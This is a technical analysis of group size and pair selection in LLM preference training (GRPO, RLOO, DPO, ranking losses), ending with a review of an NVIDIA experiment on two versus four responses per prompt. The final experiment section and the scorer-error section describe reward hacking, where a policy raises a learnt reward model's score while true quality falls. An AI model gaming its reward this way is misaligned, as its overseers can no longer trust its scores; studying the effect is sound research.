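$$\hat g_{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{\sqrt{k(N-k)}}{N}\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-).$$

In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) call this the group-standard-deviation identity, because the standard deviation in the denominator of the advantage is also the size of the update. With N = 8, the factor is 0.33 when one response is correct, 0.43 when two are and 0.50 at an even split. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the factors would be 0.11, 0.19 and 0.25. A group with one correct response therefore counts for 66% as much as an evenly split group under GRPO, and 44% as much without the division.

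The factor equals the length of the update only if s̄₊ − s̄₋ has length 1, as in the one-parameter model that Bay and Yearick use for most of their analysis. In a real network, the difference tends to be longer when one side contains a single response, because that response's noise is not averaged out. If the directions of different responses were all equally long and at right angles to each other, this would exactly offset the factor, and every mixed group would produce an update of the same length. It is safer to read √(k(N−k))/N as the strength of the useful contrast between right and wrong responses.

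### Silent groups

The factor is zero when k = 0 or k = N. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, all N responses are correct with probability pᴺ and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so

$$P(\text{silent})=p^N+(1-p)^N.$$

At p = 0.5 and N = 8 this is under 1%. At p = 0.05 it is 66%.

Bay and Yearick estimated the share of silent groups across Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems, using other researchers' records of how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each problem in 64 attempts. The expected share is 59% at N = 4, 44% at N = 8, 32% at N = 16 and 17% at N = 64. They regard 11% as irreducible because the model solved those problems either never or always. This is probably too pessimistic, since a problem with a true success rate of 1% has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts, and a larger group would eventually contain both correct and incorrect responses.

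These percentages make small groups look wasteful, but at a fixed budget it is the number of usable groups that counts. Take 64 responses to prompts that the policy solves 5% of the time:

| N | Groups | Chance that a group is mixed | Expected mixed groups | Responses in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 9.5% | 3.0 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 34% | 2.7 | 22 |
| 64 | 1 | 96% | 0.96 | 62 |

More than 90% of groups of two give no gradient, but this design still yields the most mixed groups because correct answers are scarce. There are 3.2 correct answers on average however the responses are grouped, and all three designs use nearly all of them. A larger group adds wrong answers to compare them with. At N = 2, each correct answer in a mixed group is compared with one wrong answer, while at N = 64 about three are compared with about 61, which gives a much steadier estimate of s̄₋ but for only one prompt.

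RLOO's average update is the same in all three cases because mixed groups are rare at N = 2 but have larger advantages, and the two effects cancel. Silent groups therefore add noise to RLOO without biasing it. The c₂ and c₃ terms already include that noise, so an N chosen with the formula above does not need to be raised again to allow for silent groups.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, still find a bias because they consider only mixed groups, the ones that are not silent. The mean reward equals p on average over all groups, but for p = 0.05 its average over mixed groups is 0.50 at N = 2, 0.15 at N = 8 and 0.052 at N = 64. Hard prompts therefore look easier than they are in the groups that train the policy, and their advantages come out too low. The error is reversed for easy prompts. Yang and colleagues argue that the policy learns too little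 from hard prompts as a result.

The calculation is right, but I would not follow from it that the average update is wrong.

A silent group contributes an update of zero, so the average over mixed groups equals the average over all groups divided by the chance that a group is mixed, and its direction is unchanged. If the training program replaces silent groups with fresh prompts, hard prompts yield mixed groups less often, but the average update from those groups is larger by exactly the same factor, so the overall average again keeps its direction. This holds for a single update before any clipping. Yang and colleagues report better results after reweighting the advantages by difficulty. Extra weight on hard prompts may well help, but it would change the objective rather than remove an error.

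### How N changes GRPO's objective

GRPO's division by the standard deviation does change the objective, by an amount that depends on N. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the expected directions of correct and wrong responses. The directions of all responses average to zero, because their probabilities always sum to 1, so pμ₊ + (1 − p)μ₋ = 0. The gradient of the success rate is ∇p = pμ₊. Combining the two gives

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,(\mu_+-\mu_-).$$

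With N = 2, a group is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p), and the factor √(k(N−k))/N is then 1/2. GRPO's expected update is p(1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋), which is exactly ∇p. With a very large group, k/N settles at p and the factor at √(p(1 − p)), so the expected update becomes

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(\mu_+-\mu_-)=\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\big).$$

At N = 2, GRPO maximises the average success rate. It still does at N = 3, where the expected update is √2 times ∇p. As N grows further, it moves toward maximising the average of 2 arcsin √p, which gives more weight to progress on very hard and very easy prompts. A small gain in success rate at p = 0.05 gets the same weight as an equal gain at p = 0.5 when N = 2, but 1.3 times the weight at N = 8, 2.2 times at N = 64 and 2.3 times in the limit. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that the arcsine result assumes the exact mean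 and standard deviation, which a real group only estimates.

RLOO's expected update is ∇p at every N, so it has no such effect. Subtracting the full group mean without dividing by the standard deviation gives an expected update of (N − 1)/N times ∇p, and a slightly higher learning rate offsets the difference.

In the large-group limit, Big-Math prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% would get 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation at N = 8, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with its own single parameter. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter had reached an average success rate of 0.88 without the division and 0.99 with it. Some of that gap may come from larger steps, because dividing by a number that never exceeds 1/2 at least doubles every update. Progress on one prompt also can't help another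 in this simulation, whereas it would in a language model.

With graded rewards, a small N changes the gradient more drastically. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that the two advantages in a group of two are +1 and −1 unless the rewards tie. Scores of 0.9 and 0.8 have the same effect as 0.9 and 0.2, so GRPO at N = 2 uses only which response scored higher, much as DPO does. For large groups, Vojnovic and Yun find that the objective approaches the gain in expected reward divided by the standard deviation of the reward, which depends on the gaps between rewards.

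A sweep over N with GRPO therefore changes the objective as well as the amount of noise. The same sweep with RLOO would change only the noise.

### How large a group GRPO needs to approach its limit

Bay and Yearick also calculated how large N must be for GRPO's expected update to reach a given fraction of its large-group value, counting silent groups as zero:

| Success rate p | 90% | 95% | 99% |
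|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7 | 11 | 51 |
| 0.30 or 0.70 | 9 | 14 | 61 |
| 0.10 or 0.90 | 22 | 36 | 144 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 42 | 69 | 273 |

The group size needed to keep the shortfall from the large-group update to a fraction ε is approximately N ≈ 1/(8εp(1 − p)), with ε = 0.05 for the 95% column. The formula works well for large groups but is too low for small ones at extreme success rates, where it leaves out most of the effect of silent groups. At p = 0.05, it gives 53 for the 95% target, while the exact answer is 69. The usual N = 8 reaches 93% of the large-group update at p = 0.5 but only 54% at p = 0.05.

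Bay and Yearick conclude that a uniform N gives too few samples to the hardest and easiest prompts. The table supports this only if the goal is the arcsine objective. GRPO with N = 2 follows the plain success rate exactly, yet it does worst by this measure, reaching 50% at p = 0.5 and 22% at p = 0.05. The calculation also ignores the compute needed for sampling. Going from 8 to 69 responses on a hard prompt raises the expected update by about three quarters but uses more than eight times as many samples, and the extra samples could have covered seven or eight other prompts. If the aim is to give hard prompts more weight, multiplying their advantages by a constant takes much less compute.

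### Rewards that depend on the group

So far, each response's reward has depended only on that response. Some rewards also depend on the other responses in the group. For example, a judge might score each response by how many of the others it beats, or responses that differ from the rest might get a bonus. The baseline is then no longer neutral, because changing response i also changes the other responses' rewards, which RLOO and GRPO use to compute the baseline.

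In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) derive the expected update for group methods that don't divide by the standard deviation. With N responses per group, it equals the gradient of the response's own reward minus 1/(N − 1) times the response's effect on the others' total reward. A response therefore gets credit for lowering the others' rewards. To maximise the group's total reward, the update should instead add the full effect on the others.

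When the reward is a response's win rate within its group of N responses, a response that wins more makes the others win less, so the baseline amplifies the signal by a factor of N/(N − 1), which is 2 at N = 2 and 1.14 at N = 8. For any N, the win rates in a group add up to a constant, so training cannot raise their total.

The update underweights a bonus for being different at every group size. At N = 2 both responses receive the same bonus, which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, so two different good answers get zero advantage, just as two copies of one good answer would. The update gives the bonus a third of its proper weight at N = 4 and three sevenths at N = 8, and the fraction stays below half however large N is.

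Gao and colleagues tested this by training a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of answers that people in a given country gave to survey questions. All runs used 256 responses per step. With GRPO at N = 2, the model collapsed onto the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. At N = 4 and N = 8, the error was 0.18, barely better than before training. An estimator that counts the effect on the other responses with the correct sign reduced the error to 0.08 with two responses per prompt.

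## Theory of pair selection and ranking losses

When a trainer pairs the best of N responses with the worst, N affects which responses the policy trains on as well as the amount of noise. The effect on which responses are used is easy to calculate if the scores of responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution. *Finding the Sweet Spot* uses this approximation for reward-model scores, although it notes that real scores are often skewed or clustered. The approximation does not fit right-or-wrong rewards at all.

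### How far selection reaches

Let Q be the share of the policy's responses that score below a given response. That response wins a group of N only if the other N − 1 all score lower, which has probability Qᴺ⁻¹. The best of N therefore follows the distribution

$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y|x) = N\,Q^{N-1}\,\pi(y|x).$$

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, use this formula to compare best-of-N selection with trained policies. If scores are normally distributed, averaging them over the formula gives the best score's expected distance above the mean. By symmetry, the worst score is expected to lie equally far below the mean, so the expected gap between best and worst is twice that distance. If the best response is instead paired with a random one of the other N − 1, the expected gap is N/(N − 1) times that distance,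 because the expected deviations of all N scores from the mean sum to zero.

All values below are in standard deviations of the score. The last column gives the rise in the best score since the previous row, divided by the number of responses added.

| N | Best | Best-versus-worst gap | Best-versus-random gap | Rise in best per added response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.56 |
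| 4 | 1.03 | 2.06 | 1.37 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.85 | 1.63 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 3.53 | 1.88 | 0.04 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 4.69 | 2.38 | 0.01 |

Doubling N from 8 to 16 requires eight more responses and raises the best score by about a third of a standard deviation. *Finding the Sweet Spot* approximates the best score as √(2 log N), a formula meant for large N. It gives 2.04 at N = 8, which is over 40% too high, and is still nearly 20% too high at N = 200.

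Some of Gui and colleagues' results don't assume a normal distribution. If ties are negligible, the best of N responses beats a single fresh response with probability N/(N + 1), or 89% at N = 8. The best-of-N policy's KL divergence from the original policy is log N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.20 at N = 8. They also show that no policy with the same divergence could have a win rate more than about one percentage point higher.

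At a fixed sampling budget, choosing pairs with wider gaps leaves fewer pairs. For example, 64 responses can form 32 pairs with an average gap of 1.13 or 8 best-versus-worst pairs with an average gap of 2.85. The 32 pairs have a larger total gap, 36 against 23, but training on them takes four times as much computation.

### What a faulty scorer selects

Suppose that, among responses to the same prompt, the reward model's scores and true quality are jointly normal. The expected quality gap between two responses, in standard deviations of quality, is then the correlation times the scored gap. With a correlation of 0.6, the gap of 2.85 at N = 8 shrinks to 1.71. A scorer with a correlation of 0.8 would deliver nearly as much, 1.65, from only four responses. (The relevant correlation is the one within a prompt. A correlation calculated across many prompts may be higher simply because some prompts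 are easier than others.)

Scorer error also puts some pairs in the wrong order. At a correlation of 0.6, the truly better response is rejected in 30% of pairs at N = 2. At N = 8, the rate is about 22% for best-versus-random pairs and 8% for best-versus-worst pairs. Wide gaps therefore give more accurate labels, but this does not make up for the smaller number of pairs. In the example with 64 responses, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 13 at N = 2 and by 7 at N = 8.

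A response's score can be split into a part that follows quality and an error unrelated to quality, and selecting by score favours both. When score and quality have a correlation of 0.6, the highest-scoring of eight responses is 0.85 standard deviations above average in quality and 1.14 above average in error. Selection favours quality more strongly than error only when the correlation is above 0.71.

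The same arithmetic applies to incidental traits such as length. If scores have a correlation of 0.3 with length, the chosen response in a best-versus-worst pair will be longer than the rejected one by an average of 0.34 standard deviations of length at N = 2 and 0.85 at N = 8. DPO trains on this difference whether the reward model rewards length itself or longer responses happen to be better.

In this model the quality gap and the length gap grow in proportion, so a larger N widens both without changing their ratio. Rare, extreme errors break that pattern. Suppose one response in 100 contains something that causes the reward model to wrongly give it the top score. Such a response will be the chosen one in 2% of groups at N = 2, 8% at N = 8 and 47% at N = 64. The worst of 64 responses may also be garbled or cut off, which teaches the policy little about its usual mistakes.

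*Finding the Sweet Spot* uses a similar point about outliers to explain why best-versus-worst pairs stopped helping at large N. It adds that a large reward gap saturates the DPO loss, leaving little to learn. The second argument needs an extra step, because the DPO loss starts at log 2 for every pair, however far apart the two responses score. The loss saturates only once the policy has learned to separate them, which may well happen sooner when they are very different.

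### What DPO converges to

Take two responses, y and y′, to the same prompt. Let a be how often the data contain y as chosen and y′ as rejected, and b how often they contain the reverse. If d = β[log ρ(y) − log ρ(y′)], these pairs contribute

$$-a\log\sigma(d)-b\log\sigma(-d)$$

to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives d = log(a/b), so the best possible d is the log-odds of y winning. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, state this as a lemma and note that the log-odds are infinite when one response always wins.

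A formula for the whole policy follows if the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, π_w and π_l. Then a = π_w(y)π_l(y′) and b = π_w(y′)π_l(y), and log(a/b) splits into one term for each response. The optimum is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive this result differently, without assuming that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

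For responses selected from N samples, the ratio is simple. The best has density NQᴺ⁻¹π and the worst has N(1 − Q)ᴺ⁻¹π, so when the reference model generates the samples,

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{Q}{1-Q}\right)^{(N-1)/\beta}.$$

Raising N has the same effect as lowering β. With N = 8 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 70. Once the exponent reaches 1, the weights near Q = 1 add up to infinity and the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. This already happens at N = 2 when β is below 1, as it usually is.

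This calculation takes the best response from one group and the worst from another. In practice both come from the same group, so the chosen response always has the higher score, b is zero for every pair and the log-odds are infinite. Either way, when a fixed scorer orders the pairs, the DPO loss has no finite optimum at any N, and β does not determine where training ends up. The number of steps, the learning rate and how far the network can fit all its pairs at once limit the policy instead. The choice of pairs therefore affects the path of training, so comparing selection rules requires experiments.

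A different loss can give selected pairs a finite target. IPO (identity preference optimisation) replaces the log-sigmoid with the squared distance between log ρ(y_w) − log ρ(y_l) and a fixed number. Gui and colleagues calculate the number that matches the best-of-N distribution for best-versus-worst pairs:

$$(N-1)\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{N-1}\right).$$

It is 1 at N = 2, 5.5 at N = 4 and 18.1 at N = 8, so keeping the same target while raising N would optimise for the wrong policy.

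Human judgements are noisier than a fixed scorer, so their log-odds are usually finite. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that DPO's optimum is then the same for every sampling distribution that covers all the responses if and only if the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Real preferences can be consistent and still not fit the model. If people prefer A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C 94% of the time. If the true figure is 85%, no set of scores fits all three, and DPO will fit the most frequent comparisons in the data best. More data from the same sampler would not remove this dependence on how the pairs are sampled.

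### Does the chosen response matter more?

Pan and colleagues conclude from their formula that the quality of the chosen responses dominates, while that of the rejected ones may have limited impact. Their experiments mostly support this. But the formula is symmetric in the two, since doubling π_w for a response has the same effect as halving π_l.

A small example shows when the conclusion holds. Suppose 20% of the reference model's responses are good, 60% are middling and 20% are bad. The table gives the share of good responses at the DPO optimum for several datasets, with each mix listed as good/middling/bad.

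| Chosen | Rejected | Good at β = 1 | Good at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/25/5 | 10/50/40 | 81% | about 100% |
| 70/25/5 | 10/20/70 | 65% | about 100% |
| 50/40/10 | 10/50/40 | 65% | about 100% |
| 70/25/5 | 60/20/20 | 23% | 14% |

At β = 1, making the rejected responses worse (second row) does as much harm as weakening the chosen ones (third row), because when most rejected responses are bad, the data contain little evidence against middling ones. At β = 0.1, nearly all the probability goes to the type with the highest ratio of chosen to rejected responses, so changing the rejected responses does harm only if it changes which type that is. This happens in the last row, where good responses are rejected so often that middling ones have a slightly higher ratio.

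Pan and colleagues consider a case like the first two rows at small β. They point out that two rejected distributions can differ greatly where π_w is small and still give similar ratios where π_w is large. This also requires the rejected responses to cover the weak behaviour that the reference model produces. Where both π_w and π_l are tiny, their ratio could be almost anything.

The claim is stronger when the rejected responses come from the current policy. Pan and colleagues analyse online training with a fixed set of chosen responses and newly sampled rejected ones. They show that, for small β, the DPO gradient approximates that of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses plus a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. The gradient directions of a policy's own samples average to zero, so the rejected responses add noise to the gradient but no consistent direction.

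The claim describes best-versus-random pairs well when the group is large. At the first training step, if the policy generated all N responses, the directions of the N − 1 losers must on average cancel that of the winner. The rejected response then supplies 1/N of the expected update, or an eighth at N = 8. In a best-versus-worst pair, the rejected response supplies half of the expected score gap, so the claim describes these pairs poorly.

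Even when the quality of the rejected response matters little, lowering its probability can dominate training. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, observe that the DPO loss can approach its minimum because the rejected response's probability goes to zero, whatever happens to the chosen one. In their example, the reference probabilities are 0.4 for the chosen response and 0.1 for the rejected one. With β = 0.1, moving these to 0.8 and 0.05 lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.63. Moving them instead to 0.2 and 0.001 lowers it to 0.52, even though the chosen response is then half as likely as under the reference model and about 80% of the probability lies on responses outside the pair.

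The loss largely doesn't control where that probability goes. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, show that DPO's optimum doesn't constrain the policy's probabilities for responses missing from the data. With best-versus-worst pairs at N = 8, these include the six middle-ranked responses in every group. Training a real network still changes their probabilities because similar responses share parameters. Kim and colleagues give this as one reason why chosen responses often become less likely during training. Gui and colleagues found that the freed probability tended to go to very long responses. They add a supervised loss on the best response, which stops the probabilities of the best and worst responses from falling together.

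### Three ranking losses on one list

Using the middle-ranked responses in a group requires a loss for the whole list. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) compares several such losses from the literature on search engines, where the task is to rank documents for a query. Each loss compares the reward model's scores r_i with the policy's scores u_i = β log ρ(y_i).

The *all-pairs loss* adds up the DPO loss over every pair in which response i has a higher reward than response j:

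$$L_{\text{pairs}}=\sum_{r_i>r_j}\log\big(1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}\big).$$

The *Plackett–Luce loss* is the negative log-likelihood of the full ranking. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best response from the whole list, then the best of those left, and so on. If u₍ₖ₎ is the policy's score for the response that the reward model ranks k-th, then

$$L_{\text{PL}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{u_{(k)}}}{\sum_{j\ge k}e^{u_{(j)}}}.$$

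*LambdaRank weighting* keeps the all-pairs sum but multiplies each pair by

$$\Delta_{ij}=\big|2^{r_i}-2^{r_j}\big|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau_j)}\right|,$$

where τ_i is the position of response i when the policy's own scores rank the list. (The base of the logarithm only rescales all the weights.) The first factor is large when the rewards differ a lot, and the second is large when the pair involves a position near the top. With two responses, the first two losses both reduce to DPO, and the third becomes DPO with a weight on each pair.

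The four responses from the introduction have rewards of 0.9 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.4 for C and 0.8 for D. If the policy's scores partway through training are 0.6, 0, 0.9 and 0.3, in the same order, the policy ranks the responses C, A, D, B. The reward model ranks them A, D, C, B, so the policy ranks C too high.

| Pair | Policy's score difference | Loss | LambdaRank weight | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
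| A over D | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| A over C | −0.3 | 0.85 | 0.202 | 0.172 |
| A over B | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.144 | 0.063 |
| D over C | −0.6 | 1.04 | 0.211 | 0.219 |
| D over B | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.041 | 0.023 |
| C over B | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.097 | 0.033 |

The all-pairs loss is 3.78, down from 6 log 2 = 4.16 at the start of training. For Plackett–Luce, the probability of picking A first is 0.275, that of picking D next is 0.281 and that of picking C next is 0.711. Their product is 0.055, so the loss is 2.90, down from log 24 = 3.18. The LambdaRank loss is 0.52. These totals have different scales, so it is more useful to compare how each loss divides its push among the responses:

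| Response | All pairs | Plackett–Luce | LambdaRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68% of the upward push | 58% | 54% |
| D | 32% of the upward push | 42% | 46% |
| C | 47% of the downward push | 48% | 70% |
| B | 53% of the downward push | 52% | 30% |

LambdaRank puts most of its weight on C, the response that the policy wrongly ranks first, and almost none on the near-tie between A and D. The other two losses push B down slightly harder than C, although B is already last. They use only the order of the rewards, so they would give the same result if the rewards were 0.53, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Plackett–Luce also needs a strict order, so with the checker's rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 it would have to rank one correct answer above the other arbitrarily, whereas the pairwise sums skip ties.

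At the first training step, all the policy's scores are zero, so LambdaRank's positions depend on how the program breaks ties. Plackett–Luce pushes the four ranked responses by +0.75, +0.42, −0.08 and −1.08, so the worst one gets the strongest push. This imbalance increases with N. The upward push on the best response is 1 − 1/N, which never exceeds 1, while the downward push on the worst is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. At N = 8 they are 0.88 and 1.72. If pushing down rejected responses causes problems, as Cho and colleagues argue, using this loss with long lists may worsen those problems.

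### Why six pairs are not six observations

Four responses A, B, C and D give six pairwise differences, and three of them (A minus D, D minus C and C minus B) determine the other three. At N = 8, seven differences determine all 28.

A single scoring error can likewise affect several labels. If the reward model gives A the top score when it is the worst response, three of the six labels are wrong. With six separate pairs made from 12 different responses, one error could make only one label wrong. If the scorer's errors on different responses are independent and have equal variance, the errors in the score differences A − B and A − C have a correlation of 0.5, because both include the error on A.

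The gradient is a weighted sum of four directions, one per response, as in RLOO. At the first step, the all-pairs loss weights every pair equally, so each response's weight in the sum is proportional to its wins minus its losses: +3 for A, +1 for D, −1 for C and −3 for B.

If people judged each of the six pairs separately, a mistake in one judgement would not affect the others. But the comparisons would still involve only four responses to one prompt, so they would not be independent. An analysis that treats 280,000 pairs from 10,000 prompts as independent observations will therefore produce error bars that are much too narrow. Resampling whole prompts, with all their pairs, avoids this problem.

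## A controlled experiment with a known judge

Four scored responses give three independent score differences, compared with one from a pair, so a loss computed on all four should provide more information about each prompt for training the policy. Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA tested this in February 2025 by training on two and on four responses per prompt, with the same prompts, loss and judge.

### One judge throughout

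Comparisons of training methods often take preferences from one source and test the result on an unrelated benchmark. A method can then score badly because the benchmark measures something the training data did not reward. Sun and colleagues avoid this by letting one reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, define what counts as good. It scores the training responses, and later it scores the trained policies. It doesn't need to agree with people, because the experiment only asks how well each method optimises a given judge's preferences. (The idea had precedents. *D2PO* (2024) also measured policies by the "gold" reward that supplied their preference labels.)

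The starting policies were Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 100,000 responses from a larger NVIDIA model. For the preference data, the team took 120,000 other prompts from LMSYS, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and sampled several responses to each from the starting policy. The trained policies then answered 1,024 held-out LMSYS prompts and 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. The team chose hyperparameters and checkpoints using a separate set of 1,024 prompts. The 8B results are averages over three training runs, while each 70B result comes from a single run.

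In a first trial on the 8B model, the judge's average reward and the win rate against the starting policy both rose clearly during training. Scores on MT-Bench, a popular chat benchmark, fluctuated too much to be informative. Even with a known judge, the training prompts may not match the test prompts. Training on LMSYS prompts gave a higher reward than training on synthetic prompts when the test prompts came from LMSYS (5.503 against 5.487), but a lower one on AlpacaEval (5.600 against 5.635).

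### Two losses for a list

Both multi-response losses compare the judge's scores r_i with the policy's own scores u_i = β log ρ(y_i). A constant η sets the scale of the judge's scores. The KL form is the listwise loss from the introduction, a divergence between two sets of shares:

$$L_{\text{KL}}=\sum_{i=1}^N q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i},\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{\eta r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta r_j}},\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}.$$

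With two responses and an infinite reward gap, this is the DPO loss. The squared form takes the mismatch d_i = u_i − ηr_i for each response and subtracts the mean mismatch of the others:

$$L_{\text{sq}}=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^N\Big(d_i-\frac1{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}d_j\Big)^2.$$

Both losses reach zero when every difference between the policy's scores equals η times the corresponding difference between the judge's scores. The policy is then proportional to π_ref exp(ηr/β). This target doesn't depend on N, though a larger N can help the policy approach it faster or more accurately. DPO has no such finite target when a fixed scorer orders the pairs.

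The squared form is also less listwise than it looks. Expanding the squares shows that it equals N²/(4(N − 1)) times the average of (d_i − d_j)² over all pairs in the list. At N = 4, the loss is therefore 4/3 times the average of six pairwise losses.

The two forms can divide their push very differently. The table uses the four responses from the introduction, with scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, at the first training step:

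| Response | Squared form, any η | KL form, η = 1 | KL form, η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59% of the upward push | 62% | 96% |
| D | 41% of the upward push | 38% | 4% |
| C | 32% of the downward push | 36% | 50% |
| B | 68% of the downward push | 64% | 50% |

With a large η, the KL form mostly raises the best response and lowers the bad ones about equally. The search for good settings covered η from 1 to 100 offline and from 10 to 30 online.

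### Why the squared form is RLOO

Write R_i = ηr_i − β log ρ(y_i) for the reward after subtracting a penalty for drifting from the reference. This is −d_i. It is also the reward that RLOO uses when the penalty is part of the reward, as in the formula given in *Aligning to What?* (2025). If A_i is the RLOO advantage computed from these rewards, the squared loss is half the sum of the squared advantages. Changing u_i alters response i's own term directly and every other term through the means. Because the advantages add up to zero, the two effects combine into

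$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{sq}}}{\partial u_i}=-\frac{N}{N-1}A_i.$$

The gradient of u_i is β times s_i, the gradient of log π(y_i|x). A step that reduces the loss therefore moves the parameters along

$$-\nabla L_{\text{sq}}=\frac{\beta N}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^N A_i\,s_i,$$

which is RLOO's update multiplied by βN²/(N − 1). The learning rate can absorb that constant, and setting η = 1 gives the usual scale of rewards.

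The equivalence holds only for responses sampled from the current policy. On stored responses, the same formula fits the policy's scores to the judge's by least squares, and its gradient no longer estimates the gradient of the current policy's expected reward.

In the KL form, the weight on s_i is q_i − p_i instead of the advantage. This weight always lies between −1 and 1, whereas an advantage can be as large as the reward gaps allow. Sun and colleagues compare this bounding to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Several of their online runs with the squared form crashed, while every run with the KL form remained stable, possibly in part because its weights are bounded.

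### Two responses against four

These are the offline results. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model and loss | Test prompts | Reward, N = 2 | Reward, N = 4 | Win rate, N = 2 | Win rate, N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, KL | LMSYS | 5.496 ± 0.014 | 5.525 ± 0.007 | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| 8B, KL | AlpacaEval | 5.623 ± 0.016 | 5.618 ± 0.002 | 72.8% | 72.3% |
| 8B, squared | LMSYS | 5.448 ± 0.011 | 5.445 ± 0.008 | 63.3% | 60.1% |
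| 8B, squared | AlpacaEval | 5.556 ± 0.007 | 5.573 ± 0.013 | 62.8% | 63.8% |
| 70B, KL | LMSYS | 5.774 | 5.788 | 78.7% | 77.1% |
| 70B, KL | AlpacaEval | 5.910 | 5.921 | 80.9% | 81.0% |
| 70B, squared | LMSYS | 5.710 | 5.740 | 72.1% | 76.1% |
| 70B, squared | AlpacaEval | 5.863 | 5.878 | 73.7% | 73.4% |

N = 4 adds an average of 0.014 to the reward and 0.1 points to the win rate across the eight rows. Training at N = 2 had already raised the reward by 0.22 on average, so the longer lists add about 6% to that gain. The clearest increase, 0.029 in the first row, is nearly twice the combined margin of error, but it does not appear on AlpacaEval. The win rate of the 8B squared runs on LMSYS prompts fell by 3.2 points, which is also well outside the margins of error.

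Sun and colleagues report no significant improvement from the larger N. That is a fair reading of the results, but the experiment had so few runs that it could easily have missed a benefit equal to 5% or 10% of the training gain.

Other choices had much larger effects. For the KL form on LMSYS prompts, the changes in reward were:

| Change | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| N = 2 to N = 4, offline | +0.029 | +0.014 |
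| Offline to online, N = 4 | +0.135 | +0.128 |
| True judge to learnt judge, online, N = 4 | −0.305 | −0.413 |

More data cannot explain the online advantage at 70B, because the online runs used fewer responses. They lasted at most 250 steps with 64 prompts each, so they trained on no more than 64,000 responses, against 480,000 for the offline runs at N = 4. Fresh responses also help between rounds of offline training. When the team sampled new data from the improved 70B policy and trained again on 100,000 prompts, the reward rose by another 0.12, though the second round also moved the reference policy, which allowed further drift. Kim and colleagues likewise saw rewards rise when they took the chosen responses from an improved policy, using the same reward model for selection and scoring.

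To test a learnt judge, Sun and colleagues trained a new reward model on the preference data and used it to guide online training. At 70B, more than 90% of the online gain disappeared, and the policy ended well below the offline run with N = 2. The learnt model's scores kept rising while the true judge's fell, a failure known as reward hacking. A team with a fixed set of human preferences and no access to the judge behind them therefore has more to gain from a better reward model, or from staying offline, than from sampling four responses instead of two.

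### How far the result reaches

The N = 2 and N = 4 runs used the same 120,000 prompts, a batch size of 256 and one pass over the data, which makes about 469 updates. The N = 4 runs trained on 480,000 responses and the N = 2 runs on 240,000. The extra responses favoured N = 4, yet the results differed little, which is fairly strong evidence against training on longer lists in this setting.

It provides much less evidence about how many responses to sample, because N here counts the responses that enter the loss. Each N = 2 pair was a best-versus-random pair from a larger pool. Neither the main text nor the appendix gives the size of that pool or explains how the four responses were chosen, and the pseudocode covers only the two-response case.

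The missing detail affects what the experiment tested. If the pool held four responses and the N = 4 runs used them all, both settings required the same number of samples, and the experiment tested whether the two responses left out of the N = 2 runs are worth training on. If the pool held eight and the four were drawn from it at random, the longer lists had to make up for a weaker best response, which would average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, against 1.42 in the N = 2 runs, if scores are normally distributed. In neither case did the experiment compare a policy trained on two unselected samples with one trained on four.

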